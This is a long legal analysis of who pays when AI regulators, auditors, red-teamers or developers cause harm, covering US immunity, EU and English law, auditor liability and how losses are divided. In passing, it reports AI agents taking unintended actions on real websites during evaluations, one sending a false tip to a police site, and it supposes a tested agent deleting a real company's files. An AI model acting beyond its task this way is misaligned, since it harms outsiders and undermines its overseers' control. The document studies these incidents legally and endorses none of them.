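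Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but preferred a narrower test, under which it also matters who made the decision. In his example, a dock foreman stacks bags of fertiliser too tightly. Even if the foreman carefully weighed cost against safety, the exception would not apply, because making that trade-off was not the foreman's job. The same decision by the Secretary of Agriculture would be protected.

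### What this means for officials who direct a model

Suppose officials meet a developer every week, propose wording for a chatbot's standing instructions and choose how strict its filter should be. Under *Gaubert*, none of this would expose the government to a claim, as long as the choices could involve a trade-off such as safety against usefulness. This would be true even if the officials had issued no formal order or the developer felt unable to refuse.

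In the United States, an overseer's legal exposure therefore does not grow with its involvement. The exception protects both a regulator that specifies a change and one that only reports a flaw, even though the first has contributed more to the result. In the oldest precedent, *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), victims of a huge explosion sued over fertiliser made to detailed federal requirements for export after the Second World War. The Supreme Court held that the exception covered the manufacturing requirements as well as the decision to start the programme.

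Direct edits are more likely to include mistakes that nobody could call policy. An official's decision that a filter should block a request once it is 90% likely to be dangerous is protected, but an engineer's mistake in typing 9% or installing the wrong version of the weights is not. The choice of training examples is harder to classify. The government would point out that it involves cost, speed and risk. The victim would call it ordinary engineering, but that reply is weak because in *Gaubert* the justices refused to treat the use of technical skill and business expertise as a separate, unprotected category. Scalia's test would help the victim more, since a junior engineer rarely has authority to set policy.

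If CAISI, instead of AISI, had run the hacking exercise of July 2026, its decision to open access to the live internet would probably be protected, because that access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous. Miswording the task looks more like a mistake, but a victim would still have to show that it caused the loss, and some agents misbehaved even when the task was solvable.

The savings bank regulators in *Gaubert* had broad statutory powers and a written policy on using them informally, and the presumption in that case relies on established policy of that kind. An AI agency that pressed for a change without any statute or guidelines could find the presumption harder to invoke, which limits the comparison with banking.

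If the failure occurred in military use, other rules could defeat the claim before a judge considered the exception. The Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service.

### Can the developer send the bill to the government?

A developer that has paid a victim might ask the government to reimburse it. The makers of Agent Orange tried this and lost, although the government had dictated almost everything about the product.

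Between 1964 and 1968 the government ordered the herbicide under the Defense Production Act. It prescribed the formula and told suppliers to mark the drums with an orange band and no other information about the contents. Veterans later sued nine manufacturers. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies agreed to a $180 million settlement fund. Hercules paid $18.8 million and a smaller company, Thompson, paid $3.1 million. Together they also spent more than $9 million on their defence.

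Two companies lost *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to two. They argued that whoever supplies a specification promises that it is sound. The majority agreed that the government promises a contractor that it will be able to do the job by following the specification, but held that this promise does not cover claims by people whom the product later injures.

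Thompson also argued that the government, by forcing it to make the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal fines, had implicitly agreed to cover its losses. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided. He doubted that any official would have made an open-ended promise. Congress had also passed detailed rules for granting indemnities to certain contractors, which made an unwritten indemnity less likely. The dissenters thought the facts needed further investigation.

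The immunity clause in the Defense Production Act did not help either, because the Supreme Court read it as a defence and not a promise of repayment. The lower court had read it more narrowly, as a defence only against customers whose orders the government's work had displaced. The Supreme Court affirmed on other grounds, so a victim of a changed AI model could still argue for the narrower reading.

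Settling proved costly for the Agent Orange manufacturers. They defeated the nearly 300 claimants who had stayed out of the settlement, ultimately because of the government contractor defence. An AI developer with a good defence should therefore hesitate to settle on the assumption that the government will reimburse part of the payment. The companies' appeal to fairness also failed, partly because the veterans could not recover from the government either. Reed notes in *The Supreme Court's Rejection of Government Indemnification to Agent Orange Manufacturer* that earlier courts had rejected such claims on detailed points of contract law that often hid the larger issues.

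An express promise gives much stronger protection. The savings banks in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) had contracts with the same regulator that supervised Gaubert's bank. According to the Federalist Society's summary, those contracts put the risk of a change in regulation on the government, so it owed damages when Congress changed the rules. A developer that wants protection from the cost of a government's instructions needs a written promise from an official with the power to make it.

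### Bank supervisors and European law

The EU's Court of Justice established in *Francovich* (1991) that a member state can be made to pay for losses it causes by breaking EU law. The law must be meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. Victims of poor supervision usually find the first condition the hardest to meet.

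The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Peter Paul and Others v Federal Republic of Germany* (2004). German supervisors had authorised a small bank, BVH, in 1987, although it did not belong to a deposit guarantee scheme. According to CDBF, a Swiss banking law site, they investigated its finances in 1991, 1995 and 1997 before withdrawing its licence. Peter Paul had about 131,000 marks on deposit at BVH.

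A court in Bonn ordered Germany to pay three depositors €20,000 each because it had been late in adopting an EU directive that guaranteed deposits up to that sum. The depositors also sought the rest of their money, arguing that the banking supervisor had done its job badly. The Court of Justice ruled that none of the EU's banking directives gave them a right to proper supervision, or to damages for the lack of it, provided they received the guaranteed compensation. Germany could keep its rule that the supervisor acts only in the public interest, which blocked their claim under national law.

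An AI user would probably meet the same objection. The AI Act requires authorities to protect health and safety, but that general aim does not necessarily give each person a right to damages. In *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique* (2022), a man sought €21 million from France for illness that he blamed on air pollution. The Court of Justice held that EU limits on pollution did not give individuals a right to damages. A victim could still argue that *Peter Paul* is different, because the depositors in that case were covered by a guarantee and the AI Act provides no equivalent.

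The €20,000 awards suggest a more promising claim. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it clearly gives injured people a right to compensation. Someone who lost a claim because a state missed the deadline could seek compensation from that state. But this claim would rest on the state's delay in legislating, so the AI overseer's conduct would be irrelevant.

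National law may protect the regulated company better than it protects the public. German supervisors can be liable in negligence to a bank they supervise, but the bank's depositors cannot sue the supervisors. By analogy, a developer that lost money because of a German authority's careless order might have a better claim than a user injured by the changed model.

### The duty of care in English law

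English courts apply broadly the same negligence rules to public bodies as to private people. The most important distinction is between making matters worse and failing to make them better. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by. The force was liable because the officers had caused her injury themselves. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), officers put a warning sign beside an icy road and took it away when they left. A driver died there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty on the facts alleged, because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

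By this reasoning, AISI would not ordinarily owe the public a duty to find a flaw in a model or to make a developer fix one. Its own experiments are different, because the July 2026 exercise created a new danger.

Even so, a victim of that exercise might have recovered little. English law rarely allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and malicious code often causes that kind of loss. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), a government surveyor had carelessly certified a fishing boat as stable. The buyers could not use the boat, but the Court of Appeal rejected their claim because the certificate existed to protect lives at sea, not the boat's value.

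A claimant can also allege misfeasance in public office, which requires bad faith. The official must have known that the act was unlawful, and must have known or recklessly ignored that it would probably cause harm. The liquidators of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, sued the Bank of England on this basis and dropped the case in 2005. A misfeasance claim is unlikely to help against an overseer that was merely careless with a model.

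### Do the AI bodies have immunities of their own?

No statute appears to give the EU AI Office, AISI or CAISI special immunity from damages. Each is subject to the general liability rules of the government it belongs to.

Someone harmed by CAISI would sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 the government is liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. A statute protects Britain's main financial regulators from damages unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. AISI has no such protection, which may matter if its experiments become riskier.

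The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU treaties require the Union to compensate for damage its institutions cause. The conditions resemble those for member states. A claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, which is harder to prove the more discretion the Commission had. A developer might meet this test if the AI Office ordered a change that the AI Act plainly did not permit. A user harmed by a lawful but unwise order probably could not.

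### Should regulators be immune?

Supporters of immunity worry that judges would end up setting policy. With the chemistry filter, a judge who heard only from the ten people it injured would have to decide whether protecting the other 80 was worthwhile. Burger said the purpose of the American exception was to stop courts from second-guessing policy through injury claims.

The best reply is that a narrower immunity could still prevent this. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997), a critique of *Gaubert*, proposes to protect only decisions in which authorised officials actually considered policy. A regulator that had compared the two kinds of injury would keep its immunity, while one that had never thought about first aid would lose it. This would reward careful officials, but lawyers would question them about their reasons, which the present test avoids.

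Supporters also fear that officials who could be sued would stop giving useful orders. An official who could be blamed for ordering a filter, but not for failing to order one, would have a reason not to act. In banking, according to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor’s liability after Peter Paul* (2005), depositors in Europe were already suing the supervisor after most bank failures.

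This fear is weaker in the United States, because damages usually come from a general Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget, and the official doesn't pay. But this also undermines the main argument against immunity, which is that it lets a regulator issue a careless order without consequences. If the Treasury pays, a lawsuit adds few consequences for the regulator beyond embarrassment and the work of defending the case. Defenders of immunity can also argue that elections, legislative hearings and judicial review already discipline agencies. However, those checks work best on conspicuous failures, and ten injuries scattered across a million conversations may never attract attention.

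The case against immunity is stronger when it focuses on the victims, because the filter benefits the public but harms ten people. Defenders of immunity can answer that a compensation fund would help those people without asking a judge to review the policy, but that answer is good only where a legislature has created such a fund.

Immunity also affects how agencies write their rules. Under *Berkovitz*, an agency can be sued when its staff skip a step in a testing procedure they are bound to follow, but the risk is much lower if the procedure is vague. AI overseers therefore have a legal reason to avoid the clear commitments that would make their approvals worth relying on.

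The arguments for immunity are weakest when an agency edits a model directly. Agency engineers who retrain and deploy a model are doing a developer's job. A judge can compare their testing with a careful developer's without deciding whether the government should have wanted the change.

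## What do auditors and red-teamers answer for?

Outside testers seldom have to compensate people harmed by a model, because most testers only report what they find and the developer decides what to do about it. They are more likely to be liable if they vouch for a model and someone is harmed by relying on that assurance, or if the test itself harms a third party. Private auditors also lack the government immunity that protects CAISI, so they could be liable for mistakes that CAISI would not have to pay for.

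Courts ask what a careful tester would have noticed in the same position. The answer depends on how much of the model the developer let the tester examine.

### From questions to weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around the model.

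| Access | What the tester can learn | What the tester can alter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | How the model answers the requests the tester tries | The requests, and sometimes whether the filters are on |
| Grey-box | How probable an answer is, and some of the model's internal activity | A copy of the model, by retraining it on the tester's own examples |
| White-box | All the internal activity, and how the filters work | The copy's internal activity and the goal of the retraining |
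| Outside-the-box | The training data, source code, logs and internal test results | A copy, if the developer also allows custom retraining |

The extra knowledge helps most with rare failures. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long, and the model gives each token a 30% chance after writing the previous ones. The chance of the whole answer is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A grey-box tester, who can see the probabilities, can calculate this directly. A black-box tester, who can only ask questions, would need about 500,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer once. (The calculation covers only one exact wording, and the same bad advice can take many forms.) A black-box tester could therefore miss the answer without being careless, while a grey-box tester who never checked would have less of an excuse.

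Testers also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version on sale may differ from the one tested.

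A contract should list what the tester receives, because researchers use labels such as "grey-box" differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to a company that has the logs and standing instructions of a model it deploys but not the weights. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access, so the people who tested the model before its release may be better witnesses than the regulator.

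Deeper access also lets a tester do more damage, such as by leaking the weights or a method of defeating the filters. Developers can reduce that danger by keeping the weights on their own computers and letting testers run experiments there, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access. If a tester retrains a copy and the developer then deletes it, the model that customers use stays the same. But if an auditor hands back a retrained model for release, someone harmed by that model might treat the auditor as the maker of a faulty component.

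### What the rules on access cover

The first proposals were meant to protect testers from developers. In 2024 the main AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that finds flaws, and several companies had suspended researchers' accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tested a model in good faith. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days, and avoid harming users or systems. A company could no longer be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

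This safe harbour covers liability only between the company and the tester. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and an outsider could still sue. Longpre and colleagues' draft promise doesn't oblige the company to pay what a tester owes to someone else, although they describe the arrangement as "indemnifying" safety research. The promise only commits the company to make known that the tester acted in good faith.

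Many of the same researchers went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. Again, the legal protection did not cover people whom a flaw or a test might hurt.

In Europe, the law can sometimes require a developer to give evaluators access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or by other means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took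 effect in August 2026. Article 92 has no rule on compensation, so anyone harmed by the Commission's staff during a test would have to claim under the EU's general liability rules. It is unclear whether those rules would also cover a mistake by an outside expert.

California's SB 813 links testing to liability more directly. The bill would have set up voluntary panels of outside testers and given legal protection to companies that took part, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). It stalled in 2025. In June 2026 its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the related AB 1405, said they were amending the two bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). This kind of protection would help a developer that passed a careless test, but it would give the victim more reason to sue the tester.

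### Evaluators inside the company

Some testers now work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. The hack of Hugging Face, for example, happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do this work.

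In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation. Developers would have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A separate principle would require tests by government agencies or organisations they license. None of the five principles, as Stanton reports them, settles who is liable if an evaluator makes a mistake.

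In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". A victim could quote that statement if Anthropic later tried to blame an evaluator. But it is not a promise to reimburse Accenture or METR, and it would not prevent the victim from suing them.

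Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is fair for what evaluators can see, but not for what they can enforce. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that its staff's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify METR under the independence rules for accountants. The comparison also fails on liability, because METR has neither the statutory powers nor the government immunity that the regulators in *Gaubert* had.

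Confidentiality could make it hard to judge a claim against an evaluator. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But if someone accused METR of reaching a careless conclusion, its best defence might be in the redacted material, and a court would have to decide whether to order its release.

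### When testers find a flaw, or miss one

Public institutes have already prompted several repairs. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to OpenAI's one-day fix, and AISI's reports led to a series of smaller changes. In September 2025, Anthropic described similar work with both institutes on the classifiers that guard Claude against misuse. One weakness they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a narrow patch would have left related ones open.

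Suppose the new safeguards had also blocked first-aid advice and a child had been harmed as a result. A claim would start with Anthropic, because it chose the repair. CAISI could rely on the discretionary function exception even if it had recommended the design, as long as the recommendation involved a policy choice. AISI has no equivalent exception, but it could argue that an expert company made its own decision after receiving the report. A private tester could make the same argument, unless it had designed the repair itself or had retested it and declared it safe.

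Holding a tester liable for a flaw it missed is usually even harder. *Varig* protects CAISI's choice of what to test, and AISI would not ordinarily owe the public a duty to find flaws. A private tester owes its client whatever the contract requires. An injured stranger suing that tester would have to show that it had taken on some responsibility for other people's safety.

Reporting a flaw also increases the developer's legal exposure. Before the report, the developer may be able to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. Once it receives the report, it is on notice, meaning that it knows of the danger or has enough information that it should know. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish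 the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, and the trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million. The case concerned internal tests, but a dated report from an outside tester would make it at least as hard for a developer to deny what it knew.

A report can make a developer liable for a later injury only if it concerned the danger that caused the harm, so a warning about hacking would prove little in a case about medical advice. The developer also has a reasonable time to respond. OpenAI needed only a day, but retraining can take much longer. In the meantime, a careful developer might warn users or withdraw the affected feature.

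Under US federal evidence rules, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, which gives companies some encouragement to make repairs. But the rule doesn't cover a repair made before the injury, and it doesn't normally exclude the tester's original report. If a developer receives a report in March, someone gets hurt in May and the developer fixes the flaw in June, the jury will probably hear about the report but may never hear about the fix.

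This gives a developer a reason to keep tests narrow or avoid them. The incentive weakens as outside testing becomes normal, because a developer that refuses it will look careless. The shared reporting system that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed could also put many developers on notice of a flaw at once. A company that had never hired a tester might then have to explain why it ignored a flaw that a competitor's tester had found.

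A single assessment may help both sides in a lawsuit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could cite the first conclusion as evidence that it acted reasonably, and a claimant could cite the second as evidence that the company should have been more cautious.

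### Who may rely on an auditor's word

The usual starting point for auditors' liability is the law on accountants, which mainly concerns people who lost money and is quite protective of the auditor.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Stern was insolvent, and Ultramares lost money it had lent the company in reliance on the balance sheet. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake might otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, because a jury might find that the accountants had certified the figures without genuinely believing them.

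California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is slightly more generous. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), its highest court held that people could sue an auditor for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor had intended to influence them in a particular kind of transaction. Other investors who read the audit could not recover damages for carelessness alone.

The English case is *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It claimed that the audited accounts had shown a profit when Fidelity had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a group could supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy more shares.

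A business that bought an AI service after reading a published audit, and lost money because the service failed, would probably lose a claim against the auditor under all three decisions. It would have a better chance if the auditor had written the report for that business, or for a small group of buyers considering the same purchase.

Courts are more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly performs a safety service for a client can be liable to an injured third party if it increased the risk, if it took over a duty that the client owed to that person, or if someone relied on its work. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this rule and refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that later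 exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue a magazine publisher that had put its seal of approval on the shoes she slipped in.

English judges reached a similar result in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). An inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, but it crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. The certificate existed to protect people in the aircraft, and the owner could not legally fly without it.

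### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

European courts spent years on a case that is closer to AI auditing, because the certifier examined a company's quality system rather than each product.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had implanted PIP's products in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required an independent body to assess PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants, and PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do this. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Because PIP had gone into liquidation, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

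Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect the implants or read the business records. But if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left it to national law to decide whether a careless certifier had to compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In a separate case in 2020, the same court accepted that a certifier can in principle be liable to patients under German law.

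A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court set the reversal aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The women had argued that checking PIP's purchases would have shown that it bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. Disputes over individual claims continued after the 2021 ruling.

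The duty to follow up a suspicion is the most useful part of these decisions for an AI auditor. An auditor that agreed to check only a developer's procedures might not have to test the model itself. But if it saw logs showing that the developer had switched off a filter the developer claimed to be running, the auditor would probably have to investigate. An embedded evaluator will see more evidence of this kind than TÜV Rheinland did, so its access may increase its liability.

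The comparison is weaker for honest mistakes. PIP hid its silicone on purpose, and checking its invoices was ordinary work for an auditor. No routine check would reveal that retraining had damaged a model's advice on an unrelated subject.

### The auditors under the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord will soon have to choose their outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards. Still, the omission matters for liability, because a court would have no agreed standard for judging whether an audit was careless and would have to rely on expert witnesses and practice in other industries.

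An auditor's responsibility then depends on what it undertook to check. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an audit of an AI system from an audit of the controls inside the company that provides it. The accord's assessments are mainly audits of controls. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer has a procedure for testing new filters, and one of those filters later blocks first-aid advice. If a child is injured as a result, the family's claim against the auditor would probably fail, because the auditor never said that the filter was safe. The family would have a much stronger case if the auditor had tested the filter, carelessly misread the results and published an assurance that a hospital relied on.

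The rule in *Hempstead* also covers reliance by the developer. If the developer skips its own safety tests because it trusts the auditor, a victim can argue that the auditor's carelessness let the danger go undetected. That argument is weaker if the developer also runs its own tests. Anthropic's statement that safety remains its responsibility may therefore help its evaluators too, if the company acts on it.

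TÜV Rheinland's certificate was legally required for sale, but no sale depends on the accord's audits, so an AI auditor can more easily argue that it was advising a board of directors and not protecting the public. That would change if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests by licensed organisations, because a licensed tester's approval would resemble the aircraft certificate in *Perrett*.

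Auditors can limit what they owe the developer by contract, but such a limit generally doesn't bind an injured third party. A public report offers more protection if it clearly states which version the auditor tested, what access and how much time it had, and what it did not test. An auditor that softens a finding to keep a client loses much of this protection, and if it vouches for something it doesn't believe, it may face a fraud claim like the one in *Ultramares*.

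### When the test itself harms an outsider

A test can harm people who have never used the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam.

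When a developer runs the test itself, as Anthropic did, it can't blame an overseer. It may still owe nothing if the loss is too small or of a kind the law doesn't compensate. American courts generally don't let a city recover the ordinary cost of public services, such as police time, from whoever made them necessary. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, that person would have had a far more serious claim.

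Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside firm does the testing. Suppose a red-teaming firm plans to test an agent on a simulated network, but a configuration error connects the agent to a real company's network, where it deletes files. The firm is the obvious defendant because it controlled the network and the task. The developer might share the blame if it had seen the agent do something similar and had not warned the firm. Neither could easily claim that the accident was unforeseeable after the disclosures by Anthropic and AISI in 2026.

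The company that lost its files might also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims for unauthorised access that causes at least $5,000 in losses. The access must be intentional, but it is unsettled whether a tester intends what an agent does against its instructions. A safe harbour would not protect the testing firm from this claim, because the developer can't waive another company's right to sue. The testing firm might also lose its protection against the developer, since Longpre and colleagues would require testers to avoid disrupting systems or destroying data.

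Developers have begun to set conditions for the people who test their models. After incidents on a partner's systems, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its models to follow security practices, according to Waxell, a software vendor. If a tester ignored those practices, a victim could use that failure as evidence of carelessness, even though the victim was not a party to the agreement. If the tester followed them and an agent it was testing still escaped, the victim would ask Anthropic whether the practices had been good enough.

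## How should the loss be divided?

Most of the loss should fall on whoever chose the harmful feature and on whoever knew of the danger and kept quiet. Some economists instead look only at who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and some campaigners would make the developer pay regardless of what it had been told to do. Under any of these approaches, if an authority that shares responsibility cannot be sued, its share falls on the victim or the other parties.

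### One loss under four rules

Suppose an authority orders a developer to install a specific filter against dangerous chemistry advice. An auditor tests the filter, misreads the results and approves it. The filter then blocks a parent's question about a swallowed cleaning product, and the child needs care for life. The loss is $10 million.

A court finds the developer 50% at fault because its tests had revealed the problem and it told nobody. The authority is immune, but the court finds it 40% at fault for writing the filter without consulting a poisons expert. It finds the auditor 10% at fault. These shares compare the parties' conduct, so they are separate from the probability of causation.

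| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Auditor bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability, then contribution | $10m | $9m | $1m |
| Each pays only its own share | $6m | $5m | $1m |
| Authority's share spread over the others | $10m | $8.33m | $1.67m |
| Each pays only its own share, and the developer has a complete defence | $1m | $0 | $1m |

The developer bears $9 million only if the family collects from it and it then recovers $1 million from the auditor. If the family collects from the auditor instead, the auditor can recover only the developer's $5 million, so it bears half the loss despite having a tenth of the fault. Spreading the orphan share, here the authority's $4 million, between the developer and the auditor in proportion to their fault avoids this. The developer then bears five-sixths of the loss and the auditor one-sixth, whichever of them the family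 sues.

The developer could have a complete defence despite its silence, because some defences, such as preemption, don't always depend on whether it warned anyone. Under joint and several liability, the auditor could then owe all $10 million, since a party can generally claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim.

American states differ on these rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is above 50%. The developer would owe $5 million if its share were exactly 50%, but at 51% it would owe the whole $10 million, less whatever it recovered from the auditor. A Texas jury can also assign a share to someone it can't order to pay.

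California makes each negligent defendant liable for only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering, but keeps joint liability for costs such as medical care. If medical care and lost earnings made up $6 million of the loss, the family could collect all of that and 60% of the remaining $4 million, or $8.4 million in total. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a mechanical grape harvester had injured a young farm worker whose employer was immune from being sued. The state's highest court confirmed that an immune party's share still counts, so the harvester's manufacturer did not have to pay the employer's share of compensation for the worker's pain and suffering.

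### The European rule

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The companies then divide the loss under national law. A company that builds another firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm, but only if the software firm is small.

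A third party's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce what a company owes the victim. The directive's preamble mainly covers hackers who exploit a weakness in a product, but an authority that wrote a bad filter would be a third party too. So the developer would owe the family the full loss, and would have to use national law to recover the authority's 40%. The auditor only tested the filter, so the family would need a separate negligence claim against the auditor.

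But if the developer can use the directive's defence for complying with a legal requirement, it owes nothing, even though its fault in the example is 50%. The directive therefore gives a developer either full protection or none, which is a poor fit for harm that two parties caused together.

### Prevention, fault, control and benefit

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Steven Shavell later modelled how liability rules affect how carefully people act and how much risky activity they undertake. On this view, the court should ask what each party could have done about the filter, and at what cost.

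Suppose a $50,000 test, followed by a repair, would have cut the chance of the $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, so the test was well worth running. The developer could run it more cheaply than the authority, which has neither the model nor the staff and might have had to spend $600,000. But the test would have prevented nothing unless the authority then let the developer repair the filter, and only the authority can change the order. The principle therefore makes the developer responsible for finding the fault and the authority responsible for responding to it, so a failure by either could justify making that party pay.

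European lawmakers have used similar reasoning. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), the proposals then before the EU placed each duty, including the duty to compensate, on the party best able to deal with the risk. However, the proposals were about developers and the companies using their systems, not an authority that redesigns a filter.

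Dividing the loss by fault rewards a party for having been careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, but accepts that victims may struggle to prove what a company did wrong. He would let a jury infer negligence when a model is clearly less safe than people may legitimately expect. In the example, this would help the family show that somebody had been careless, but not whether it was the developer or the authority.

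A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, bases liability on control. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters the AI model. The institute counts government bodies among the "persons" the bill covers, so an authority that retrained a model itself could be that third party, but one that required the developer to install a particular filter probably could not.

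American environmental law goes further in holding a government liable for the control it exercises. During the Second World War, the US government required a factory in Virginia to make a strong rayon for military tyres. In *FMC v. Department of Commerce* (1994), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government was involved closely enough to count as an operator of the plant, and so shared responsibility for cleaning up the waste. The comparison supports holding an authority liable when it runs a developer's work in detail. But the government could be held liable in that case only because Congress had waived its immunity for such clean-ups, and Congress has passed no similar waiver for AI.

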